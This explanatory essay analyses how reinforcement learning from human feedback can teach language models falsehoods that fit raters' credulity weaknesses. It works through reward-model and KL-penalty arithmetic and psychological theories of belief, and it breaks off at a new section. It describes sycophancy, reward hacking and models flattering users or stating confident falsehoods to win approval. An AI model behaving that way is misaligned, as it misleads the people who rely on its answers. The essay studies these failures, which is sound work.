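# Which falsehoods an AI trained on human approval will learn first

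## How AI models are trained on human approval

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of writing. At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to write about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a large part of how developers turn such a model into a usable assistant. It trains the model towards answers that people, or models imitating people, rate highly.

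RLHF suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or clarity, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But it rewards the answers people approve of, whether or not they are true. People have credulity weaknesses, which are regular ways in which they accept or approve false claims more than the evidence warrants. Training on their approval can push a model towards the falsehoods that fit those weaknesses.

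RLHF is now only part of this later training. Developers also fine-tune models on example answers, and they increasingly use automatic checkers, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution. A pleasant tone does not affect the result of such a check. But most questions that come up in conversation have no automatic checker, so training on them still depends on somebody's preference.

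### From a choice to a score

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether sugar makes children hyperactive, and the model produces two answers. The true answer is plain: "No, controlled trials have not found that it does." The false answer is warmer and more vivid: "You're right to worry. A rush of sugar overloads a child's developing brain, which is why birthday parties end in tears."

A rater, meaning a person who judges AI-written text, picks the answer they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare, and there were some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any single comparison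 is noisy evidence, and the method relies on having a great many of them.

The picks go into a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which text raters would prefer. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns one number for an answer instead of more text. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects those numbers to the raters' choices. For the false answer F and the true answer T:

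$$P(F \succ T) = \frac{e^{r_F}}{e^{r_F}+e^{r_T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_F-r_T)}}$$

Here $P(F \succ T)$ is the probability that a rater prefers F to T, $r_F$ and $r_T$ are the scores of the two answers, and $e$ is the constant 2.718… Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If F scores one point higher, it is predicted to win 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

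If 60 of 100 raters prefer the false answer about sugar, that answer's best-fitting lead is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41 points. The formula does not include whether sugar has any effect on children.

A reward model that accurately predicts raters' choices will also reproduce any regular weakness in their judgment, so making it more accurate would not remove the weakness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, compared its reward models' predictions with the choices of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). For models trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the predicted rates at which crowdworkers would prefer one response to another matched the actual rates very closely.

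### From a score to a changed model

In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs, with much the same aim. Without checks, this training goes wrong because the reward model has learned from ordinary answers, and its scores mean little for text unlike anything the raters saw. Lambert mentions models that repeated rare tokens because doing so raised the score.

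Developers therefore charge the model for drifting from its starting point. The charge is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the model gives to prompts $x$. In the second, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, each treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the model in training often produces text that the starting model would hardly ever produce. The number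 $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the exact solution to this problem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, though their $\beta$ is inverted, so a larger value means a stronger push. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose there are only two answers, the starting model gives the false answer about sugar 20% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 0.41 points higher. The probability of the false answer then rises to 27% with $\beta = 1$, 66% with $\beta = 0.2$, and 94% with $\beta = 0.1$.

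The raters were split 60 to 40, and the model ends up at 94 to 6. Training exaggerates the raters' division of opinion, more so the harder it pushes. The same arithmetic works equally well for the truth. If 60 raters in 100 had preferred the plain answer, the strongest of these settings would have cut the falsehood from 20% to under half a percent. The result therefore depends heavily on which answer most raters prefer for a given sort of claim. The KL penalty slows the shift toward that answer but doesn't change its direction.

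These figures describe an idealised calculation that real training only approximates. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring text. Lowering $\beta$ increases this pressure, and training for longer also increases it up to a point.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to apply pressure, and it leaves the language model unchanged. A developer draws N answers to the same prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the top one. If the false answer always outscores the true one, the parent gets a true answer only when all N draws are true. With the same 20% starting rate for the falsehood, best-of-4 returns it 59% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time. These values of N are realistic. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 when they showed crowdworkers answers selected this way.

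Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so in this toy case a lead of a hundredth of a point does as much harm as a lead of three points. Real scores vary with the wording of each answer, so the scores of the true and false versions overlap and a small average lead has less effect. Researchers like the method because they can increase N to select more strongly for high scores and see what becomes more common, without retraining anything.

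When a language model is trained too much against a reward model, its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers peaks and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimization. Bai and colleagues tested for it by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and graded it with the other. According to Lambert, the gains stopped carrying over after roughly 150,000 training samples. The test works well for detecting quirks of a single reward model but poorly for detecting weaknesses that come from raters' credulity, because the same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves. If they were inclined to believe the story about sugar, both reward models would have learned to score it highly, and grading with the second would not have revealed the problem.

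### Who does the judging

The preferences used in training come from paid raters, users and other AI models, and each may be fooled in different ways.

Paid raters follow instructions and often judge answers to questions that don't matter to them personally. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" response and told them that lying isn't helpful. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere, a falsehood that one click would have exposed. The crowdworkers' choices matched those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written, so they also had to guess what the customer wanted. A rater in that position can easily end up rewarding whatever looks like a well-informed answer.

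Users judge answers to their own questions, usually by tapping a thumbs-up or similar button. They know what they wanted, and many already have a view. A parent who asks whether sugar makes children hyperactive probably suspects that it does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgment) when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the question. They have not tested this. If they are right, the effect would not be limited to users, since Anthropic's paid crowdworkers also wrote their own prompts.

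*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict when a user of its chatbot would put a heart on a message. Users did so for about one message in a thousand, and the hearts clustered around companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Some hearts went to factual answers that users believed were correct. The reward model was still poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, either because the hearts carried little information about truth or because the model failed to learn it.

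AI judges are much cheaper than people, and developers now use them on a large scale. A developer gives a capable language model two answers, perhaps with a list of principles, and asks which answer is better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". People disagree with each other and with themselves, but many of their errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons, whereas an AI judge consistently repeats the same ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, adds that the trained model inherits the judge's blind spots. AI judges also tend to prefer their own writing.

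On the sugar question, an AI judge might well do better than either kind of human, because the trials are in its training data. It would be less useful against a falsehood that its own training had taught it to favour. Lambert's "low-bias" label should not reassure anyone too much about human judges. A credulity weakness is by definition the part of human error that does not cancel out, and the arithmetic above shows how little of it is enough under strong optimization. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgments goes into the leading models.

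### Five responses that are easily confused

The parent who reads the false answer about sugar may believe its claim. They may remember the claim next week, whether or not they believed it. They may share it with other parents, and people sometimes share a story they doubt because it is funny or alarming. They may be persuaded by it, which means it changed their view. Someone who already blamed sugar can believe the claim without being persuaded by it. They may also approve of the answer, by picking it over another or tapping a heart.

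These often go together, but each can occur without the others. A reader can approve of a kind, well-organised answer while doubting one of its claims, or believe an unwelcome answer and give it a thumbs-down.

In the Meta experiment, training on approval reinforced a behavior that makes no claim anyone could believe, remember, share or be persuaded of. Han and colleagues gave the predicted hearts three different weights in training and tested the resulting models on live users. The strongest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%. The model's tone became more cheerful, and it also began to say goodbye for no reason. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to earn a heart in the training data, and their share of responses rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

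RLHF trains a model on which answers people approve of, but most research on credulity measures something else. Psychologists ask people to rate headlines as true or false, test what they recall, count what they retell or forward, or compare their opinions before and after an argument. These findings bear on AI training only to the extent that the same weakness also affects how people choose between two answers. This seems likely for some weaknesses, since a rater who believes a claim has one less reason to mark the answer down. It is much less obvious for a story that people retell because it is disgusting or frightening.

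The false answer about sugar agrees with the parent, warns of a danger to a child, gives an explanation simple enough to repeat, and sounds confident. Raters may reward some of these appealing features a great deal and others hardly at all, and the model will learn some of them sooner than others. Which kinds of falsehood become common first as optimization pressure rises?

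## Theories of how people guard against false claims

Which falsehoods an AI learns first from human approval depends partly on how people decide what to believe, and psychologists disagree about that. Some think that people check most of what others tell them and are, if anything, too hard to convince. Others think that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and doubt it only if they have the time and attention. If people check, training on their approval should favour false answers that look trustworthy, but if they believe by default, they should approve almost any false answer that reads smoothly.

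### Why listeners can't be too easy to fool

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people have a set of mental checks, called epistemic vigilance, on what others tell them. Its reason is that listeners want true and relevant information, whereas speakers want to have some effect on the listener and so do best to choose the message most likely to have it, true or false. RLHF puts a language model in the speaker's position, even if the model has no intention to deceive, because training rewards the effect its text has on a rater.

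Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the paper's authors, explained the evolutionary side of the argument, which goes back to the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Senders and receivers must both gain from communication on average, or senders would evolve to stop sending and receivers would evolve to stop paying attention, much as cave animals lose their sight. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can rely on the display because a sick or injured gazelle could not perform it. A foetus has no such reliable way to signal what it needs. It releases large amounts of hormones to draw more resources from its mother, but her body releases large amounts to counter them, and she ends up giving about as much as she would have anyway.

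Mercier argues that people could not have come to rely on communication for almost everything they do if listeners had been easy to exploit. Our distant ancestors probably put little trust in one another's signals, since chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Better checks then allowed people to accept more. Mercier therefore rejects the idea that humans started out gullible and grew warier in an arms race with liars, and he now prefers the name "open vigilance", which he uses in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

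The argument gives good reason to think that listening to others has benefited people on average. But people's checks on what they hear could still fail in predictable ways, and the argument assumes that listeners who are repeatedly harmed will eventually stop listening. That correction is weak in AI training. A paid rater who approves a false answer loses nothing. A parent who bans sugar because of a chatbot's false claim may never discover the mistake, and so have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

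### Plausibility, source and argument

The most basic check compares a claim with what the listener already believes. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019) calls this plausibility checking: the more a claim clashes with existing beliefs, the more likely people are to reject it. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, so Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners check it against the related beliefs that came to mind as they understood it, which takes little extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that doctors train for many years, so you reject either Lucy's claim or your belief that Gil is a doctor, whichever you are less sure of.

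The check works here only because the reader thinks of how long medical training takes. A false claim will pass if it contradicts nothing that comes to mind. For example, the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive can pass because few parents have read the trials that contradict it, while most can remember a birthday party where children ended up crying.

People also check the source. A good informant must be competent (know the truth) and benevolent (want to share it). Ideally, a listener would judge both afresh for each topic and occasion. In Sperber and colleagues' example, you can trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Such judgments take effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. In one experiment the paper describes, people judged the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their judgments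 correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had unlimited time.

Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor who didn't have his wallet. The man looked respectable and had a business card. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* retells the story and gives Mercier's explanation that he relied on a coarse cue and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face.

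People have less information for judging a chatbot as a source than for judging a person. *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI* (2026), a study of trainee science teachers, points out that there is no human speaker with a track record to inspect, and that the text can simulate competence. When a rater compares two answers, both often come from the same model, so the source's real reliability gives no reason to prefer either. The answers then differ only in wording, and a rater who looks for competence or goodwill will find it in the tone.

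A good argument can overcome a failed plausibility check. In another of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy might have rejected a flat statement that Steve has a girlfriend, but thinking about the visits makes the idea easier to accept. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people often change their minds readily when somebody shows them the right solution to a logic puzzle, even if they were sure of a wrong one.

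Logic puzzles make arguments easy to judge, because they contain everything the listener needs. In everyday conversation, a speaker can leave out relevant facts. If Barbara cites Steve's trips as evidence that he has a new girlfriend, she has no reason to mention that a new client would explain them just as well. Sperber and colleagues think that reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments, which would explain why people mostly look for reasons that support their own side. This works well when people who disagree examine each other's reasons. But usually nobody argues against a chatbot's answer, and a chatbot trained for approval may include only the facts that support its conclusion.

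### The case that people believe first

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues challenged the idea that people check a claim before believing it. In 1990 they taught people supposed words of Hopi, a Native American language, with sentences such as "A monishna is a star". The experimenters followed each sentence with a signal that it was true or false, and sometimes distracted people during the signal. Distracted people later remembered many false sentences as true, but far less often remembered true sentences as false. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement in understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. Psychologists call this the Spinozan model, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. In the rival Cartesian model, named after René Descartes, people can understand an idea without yet believing or disbelieving it.

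A 1993 follow-up suggested that these errors affected judgment as well as memory. People read a crime report in which some details were labeled false. When distracted, they recommended longer prison sentences if the false details made the crime look worse than if they made it look better.

In *Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum extend Gilbert's theory and use it to argue against Mercier and Sperber. Belief, they write, is "dumb, cold, and cynical". It is dumb because people accept claims automatically. Their main evidence is the illusory truth effect: people rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, even one like "The Earth is a perfect square". Belief is cold because people revise most of their opinions sensibly, and readily accept that the Nile is longer than the Amazon when they see the evidence. It is cynical because people can also reject claims that are implausible or come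 from a bad source. But rejecting a claim takes attention, which people mostly give when they expect an attack on something they believe. A "psychological immune system" gives extra protection to beliefs central to a person's self-image.

Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people can be vigilant but deny that they usually are. Their best evidence is that labels marking a headline as true or false work better when they appear after the headline than beside it. The timing should hardly matter if people are always on guard, but it makes sense if rejection is fragile and people do it better when they can deal with the headline before the label. Porot and Mandelbaum also argue that belief is far older than human communication, because many animals have beliefs. This is less damaging to Mercier's view, since he can agree and still hold that the checks on other people's claims came later.

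Timothy Levine reaches a similar view from research on lying. His *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* holds that people presume honesty, and that the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them until something triggers suspicion. He thinks this is a good arrangement because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, though it lets liars get through. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* reports that people in lie-detection experiments typically tell lies from truths with 54% accuracy and catch fewer than half of the lies. Levine's first experiment, with Steven McCornack, made people suspicious, and they still leaned towards belief. Telling raters to watch out for falsehoods may therefore not fix the problem.

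These experiments mostly test judgments of sincerity, though, and a sincere speaker can be wrong. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, also says that deliberation improves accuracy when the content of a message gives real evidence about whether it is honest. A rater who knows the subject may be able to use such evidence, unlike one who goes by tone.

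Sperber and colleagues point out that participants in Gilbert's experiments had little reason to take in the correction, because nothing follows from learning that a monishna is *not* a star. When Uri Hasson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2005 with sentences that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they found no automatic acceptance.

The other weakness is that someone who has forgotten whether a sentence was true or false may guess "true", as most statements are. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, such as "Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives". Badges marked most of the claims as true or false. The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. In a group that saw mostly true claims, people remembered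 62% of the "true" badges and 66% of the "false" ones on claims they recognised. In a group that saw mostly false claims, the figures were 61% and 57%. Neither group showed the clear advantage for "false" badges that the Spinozan model predicts. People's guesses reflected the mix of claims they had seen, with the first group guessing "true" about 70% of the time and the second about 27%. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a similar theory of lie detection, in which people without useful cues make an educated guess that the speaker is honest.

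Porot and Mandelbaum reply that critics often compare Gilbert's results with studies that did not distract participants, even though distraction is what should stop people from rejecting false claims. This objection applies to the jam experiment. But Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder used distraction in 2019 and found that it weakened memory for "true" labels, which Gilbert's model does not predict. Porot and Mandelbaum also say that a habit of guessing "true" would be no better than gullibility. This is a reasonable point about AI training, since a rater's guess counts as much as a firm belief.

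The best recent evidence for Gilbert's theory is Mikell and Powell's *Illusory implications* (2025). In three experiments, they showed people statements, warned them that some were false, and later asked about different statements that followed from the originals or contradicted them. One original falsely claimed that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903. People who had read it were more inclined to think that the race went on during the world wars. Exposure also lowered belief in statements that the originals contradicted. It is hard to see how familiarity could lower belief, though it could raise it, so people had probably come to believe the originals a little. The effect was small. In the third and most careful experiment, with 475 people, the interval estimate for the effect only just excluded zero in the main analysis and included zero in a simpler one.

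It seems doubtful that people automatically believe everything they read, but reading a claim does seem to make them believe it a little. A rater who compares two answers reads both, so this effect should help the true answer as much as the false one. The advantage goes to the claim the rater has already heard elsewhere, and many parents have heard for years the false claim that sugar makes children hyperactive.

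### Religion, propaganda and advertising

If people are vigilant against false claims, the popularity of so many false beliefs needs explaining. Sperber and colleagues argue that religious believers only half understand many doctrines and leave their interpretation to authorities, so believers have no definite claim to test for plausibility and reject. People may also go along with an idea, with little commitment to its truth, because sharing it marks them as members of a group.

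Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, extends this to most falsehoods that become popular. He says people hold them "reflectively", meaning the beliefs have little effect on what else they think and do. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of conspiracy theories. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet out of fear, but people who say the CIA organised the September 11 attacks announce it freely, even though an agency capable of that would be dangerous to accuse. The online magazine UnHerd reports that the book makes a similar point about flat-earth believers, who keep the belief separate from the rest of their lives.

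This may mean that human judgment is better than its reputation, but it doesn't help much with RLHF. Raters don't have to act on a belief to prefer an answer that repeats it. Their choice has no consequences for them, so even an idle opinion can decide it.

Mercier argues that propaganda and other attempts to persuade large groups nearly always fail. According to UnHerd, he found that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches won over few Germans. Porot and Mandelbaum object that recent research on false news comes largely from American elections. They cite a survey in four Sahel countries in West Africa, where false stories about the French army circulated widely on WhatsApp. WhatsApp users were more hostile to France than non-users, and frequent users were more hostile than occasional ones. This is consistent with the stories having persuaded people, but people who already disliked France may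 also have spent more time in WhatsApp groups that shared them.

Advertising is the most relevant case here because Mercier concedes that minor features can decide a choice between similar options, and RLHF depends on such choices. In a passage quoted by Traditions of Conflict, he writes that many brands of toothpaste or soda are practically identical, so it is normal for a place on the shelf or an appealing advert to tip the choice. A company can profit from this without persuading anyone that a claim is true. Two answers from the same model are often about as similar, so a pleasant phrase may be enough to decide which one a rater prefers.

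The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict objects that people's checks on false claims evolved among neighbours and may not suit a world of mass media, and that people who reject whatever doesn't fit their views will be credulous about whatever does. Mercier largely agrees that the modern environment is strange. He told 80,000 Hours that food is a fair comparison, because cheap calories surround us, yet even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. He thinks the more common mistake today is rejecting accurate information, a tendency researchers call skepticism bias. In 2010, he and his co-authors were less optimistic, writing that the checks are not geared to filtering information that spreads through whole populations.

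The comparison with food is less reassuring than Mercier intends. A 10% surplus makes people overweight because it adds up day after day. Small errors in the same direction also add up in RLHF.

### What training would exploit

If people are vigilant about false claims, training on their approval should teach a model to imitate the signs they check. Agreeing with the reader makes a claim seem plausible, warmth suggests goodwill, confidence suggests competence, and detail and citations look like good evidence. A gazelle that jumps on the spot gives a reliable signal of strength because weak gazelles can't do it, but a language model can write a confident sentence about a falsehood as easily as about a fact. *Beyond checking* (2026), discussing students who use AI, points out that the text can be fluent and sound expert without the knowledge those qualities would suggest in a person.

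Some signs are harder to fake, such as a sum that the rater can redo. Vigilant raters should push a model towards the truth in those cases, but the model should still learn falsehoods where checking takes more effort than raters will spend. Citations fall in between, because they can expose a false claim, but only if someone follows them. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (2026) notes that people rarely do so and judge by surface cues instead. Anthropic's crowdworkers behaved this way when they preferred answers with dead links.

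Default acceptance leads to a different prediction. If raters would believe either answer about sugar, their belief gives neither an advantage. If the two answers were equally appealing in other ways, their scores would be equal, and the false one would stay at its initial 20% however strong the training was. Raters who believe everything neither reward nor penalize falsehood itself, so a falsehood can spread along with any warm or vivid phrasing they like. However, Porot and Mandelbaum expect people to resist claims that threaten beliefs they care about. Their theory and Mercier's therefore both predict that models will learn to agree with people, so finding such agreement would not show which theory is right.

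A better test would remove the confidence, detail and citations from a false answer while keeping it easy to read. If Mercier is right, approval should fall sharply, because those features got the answer past raters' checks. If Gilbert is right, approval should fall only to the extent that raters liked those features for their own sake.

The two accounts may also fit different raters. Sperber and colleagues expect people to spend almost no effort checking information that has no bearing on their own lives. A paid rater who judges an answer to a stranger's question about sugar has about as little at stake as Gilbert's participants had in the meanings of Hopi words. The parent who asked the question has more reason to be careful, but also has an opinion to protect.

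The way people give feedback should also affect which false claims they catch. A rater comparing two contradictory answers can't accept both, so the contradiction may prompt a check, while a user who taps a thumbs-up under a single answer gets no such prompt. Even in a comparison, a long answer can include false details that the other answer doesn't mention and so doesn't contradict.

Two further candidates come from research on content biases, which are tendencies to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. People may believe warnings more readily than equivalent good news, because ignoring a real danger can do more harm than heeding a false alarm. Researchers call this negatively biased credulity. Surprising or outrageous claims attract attention because they would matter a lot if they were true. But they also clash with what people already believe, so checking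 their plausibility should make people less likely to accept them.

The table lists eight candidate weaknesses and applies each to the parent's question about sugar.

| Candidate weakness | Theory behind it | What a false answer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with prior beliefs | Plausibility checking; the psychological immune system | Confirm that sugar is to blame |
| Flattery and warmth | The check on a source's goodwill | Praise the parent for noticing |
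| Confidence | The check on a source's competence | State the link without any doubt |
| Detail, length and citations | The checks on competence and argument; in Gilbert's account, too much to read leaves less attention for rejection | Describe a mechanism and list several studies |
| Fluent or familiar wording | Default acceptance; the illusory truth effect | Use the familiar phrase "sugar rush" |
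| Claims that are costly to check | Limited effort for vigilance; no trigger for suspicion in truth-default theory | Appeal to changes in brain chemistry |
| Danger and negativity | Negatively biased credulity | Warn of lasting harm to the child |
| Novelty, outrage and disgust | Content biases in attention and retelling | Allege that sweet manufacturers hid the evidence |

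## What decides which weakness is exploited first

The mathematics of RLHF suggests that how quickly a model learns a falsehood depends both on how much raters like it and on how often the starting model already produces it. The model may therefore not learn the most appealing falsehoods first. For example, raters may love a certain kind of false alarm, but if the model hardly ever writes one, training will have few examples to reward at first.

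Shapira and colleagues worked this out for sycophancy, but the result applies to any other feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as an invented statistic or a needless warning.

### How fast a feature spreads

Take one prompt and all the answers that the starting model might give to it. Recall that in the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{br}$, where $r$ is its score and $b = 1/\beta$ is the optimization pressure. Let $g$ be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the others. The feature's frequency then changes by

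$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\; e^{br})}{\mathbb{E}[\,e^{br}\,]}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if answers with the feature tend to have a larger $e^{br}$ than answers without it. Both terms describe the starting model's answers, so a developer could in principle predict the direction of the change without training anything.

When the pressure is weak, $e^{br}$ is close to $1 + br$, and the formula becomes much simpler:

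$$\text{change in frequency} \;\approx\; b \; p(1-p)\; \Delta$$

Here $p$ is the feature's starting frequency and $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the average score of answers with the feature minus the average score of those without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers have the feature. It is 0.21 when 30% have it and about 0.02 when 2% do. Training moves probability from one kind of answer to the other, and it moves little at first if either kind is very rare.

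Shapira and colleagues conclude from this that if a model is sure of a fact whatever the user believes, training hardly increases its agreement with the user's mistake, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. This holds only under weak pressure, since a large enough $e^{br}$ can make up for a tiny $p$.

The formula doesn't require raters to like the feature itself. Meta's chatbot may have picked up its goodbyes this way, since users could easily have given hearts at the end of a pleasant chat without caring about the word "bye". Falsehoods can spread the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters can't tell true answers about sugar from false ones but give vivid answers an extra point. If 60% of the starting model's false answers are vivid and only 20% of its true ones are, false answers score 0.4 points higher on average.

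At $b = 1$, rewarding vividness would raise false answers from 20% to 27%, almost exactly as much as rewarding falsehood directly would. At $b = 10$, a direct reward of 0.4 points for falsehood would raise them to 93%, but the reward for vividness would raise them only to 43%. By then nearly every answer is vivid, and vivid true answers score as well as vivid false ones. So a falsehood that spreads only because of the style it usually comes in will level off. If Gilbert is right that people accept whatever they read, most falsehoods should behave this way.

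### How raters create a reward gap

When a user states a mistaken belief, raters will sometimes compare an answer that agrees with the mistake to one that corrects it. Only these comparisons can teach the reward model whether raters prefer agreement to correction. If both answers repeat the mistake, the rater can pick the better-written one but has no way to reject the error.

Shapira and colleagues summarise raters' bias in mixed comparisons with one number. For each mixed pair, take the probability $P$ that raters prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over all such pairs:

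$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B$ equals the reward gap. If the formula fits less well, the gap is still positive whenever $B$ is positive and large compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

$B$ can be positive even when the rater doesn't share the user's mistake, because agreement may feel kinder. It can also be positive for users on both sides of a dispute, since it measures agreement with whoever is asking, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side would not remove it.

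Because $B$ averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but the reward gap $B$ is about −0.09, because the fawning answers' log-odds are negative enough to outweigh the polite answers' small positive log-odds.

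Shapira and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee it a higher average reward. With these invented numbers, though, this gives little protection, because training reduces agreement only while $b$ is below about 0.1. Beyond that, training has removed so many of the grovelling answers that the growing share of polite ones increases agreement overall, so raters who punish only the crudest flattery will mostly teach a model to flatter more politely.

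### Why "first" differs from "strongest"

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three features of false answers differ in starting frequency and reward gap. Agreement with the user's error is fairly common at the start, unsupported detail is very common, and false alarms are rare. The gaps correspond to raters preferring agreement in 60% of mixed comparisons, unsupported detail in 57% and false alarms in 69%. If each gap stays constant and each feature develops separately, training multiplies the odds of a feature by $e^{b\Delta}$.

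| Feature | Start | Reward gap | $b = 1$ | $b = 5$ | $b = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's error | 30% | 0.4 | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| Unsupported detail | 50% | 0.3 | 57% | 82% | 95% |
| False alarm | 2% | 0.8 | 4% | 53% | 98% |

At $b = 1$, agreement has risen by nine percentage points, unsupported detail by seven and false alarms by only two. An observer would conclude that the model was becoming sycophantic and might not notice the false alarms. False alarms overtake agreement at about $b = 7.6$, when each appears in 90% of answers, and are the most common of the three at $b = 10$.

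The order also depends on how growth is measured. At $b = 1$, false alarms have more than doubled while agreement has risen by less than a third, so false alarms come first from the beginning in relative terms. Percentage points better measure how many extra falsehoods users see, but relative growth is more useful as a warning. It depends mainly on the reward gap, so it gives an early sign of which features will dominate later.

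Best-of-N sampling can only choose among the answers it has drawn, so it can miss rare features. Even if a false alarm always outscored everything else, best-of-16 would return one only 28% of the time, because the other batches would not contain any. If agreement always scored highest instead, best-of-16 would return it 99.7% of the time. An experiment that uses best-of-16 to test what raters' preferences lead to could therefore miss a rare weakness that longer training would exploit.

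Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a rival way to predict what a model will exploit. They borrow from the economics of employment, where workers neglect the parts of a job that their employer doesn't measure. Their model has an AI dividing limited effort among different qualities of its work, and gives each quality a "distortion index":

$$D = \lambda\,\frac{r}{w} + (1-\lambda)$$

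In this formula, $w$ is how much the quality really matters, $r$ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\lambda$ is how far the AI follows the evaluation instead of the real goal. The AI puts too much effort into qualities with an index above 1. In one example, raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, so the evaluation gives user satisfaction too much weight and the AI becomes sycophantic. Qualities that the evaluation misses entirely have the lowest index and are neglected most.

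The index does not include how often the starting model shows a behavior, so it is a better guide to where heavy training ends up than to what appears first. Its ranking is also exact only if every quality is equally hard to improve, and sounding pleasant is much easier than getting a fact right.

The calculation in the table has its own simplifications. Treating the features separately is exact only if they occur independently in the starting model's answers and their rewards add up. But a false alarm usually comes with some unsupported detail, so raters who like one will also help the other to spread. The reward model also needs data on each feature. A random pair of answers is mixed, with the feature in only one of them, 42% of the time for agreement but only 4% of the time for false alarms. A rare feature therefore spreads slowly, and the reward model has few comparisons to learn from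 about how much raters like it.

### When a few exceptional answers change the result

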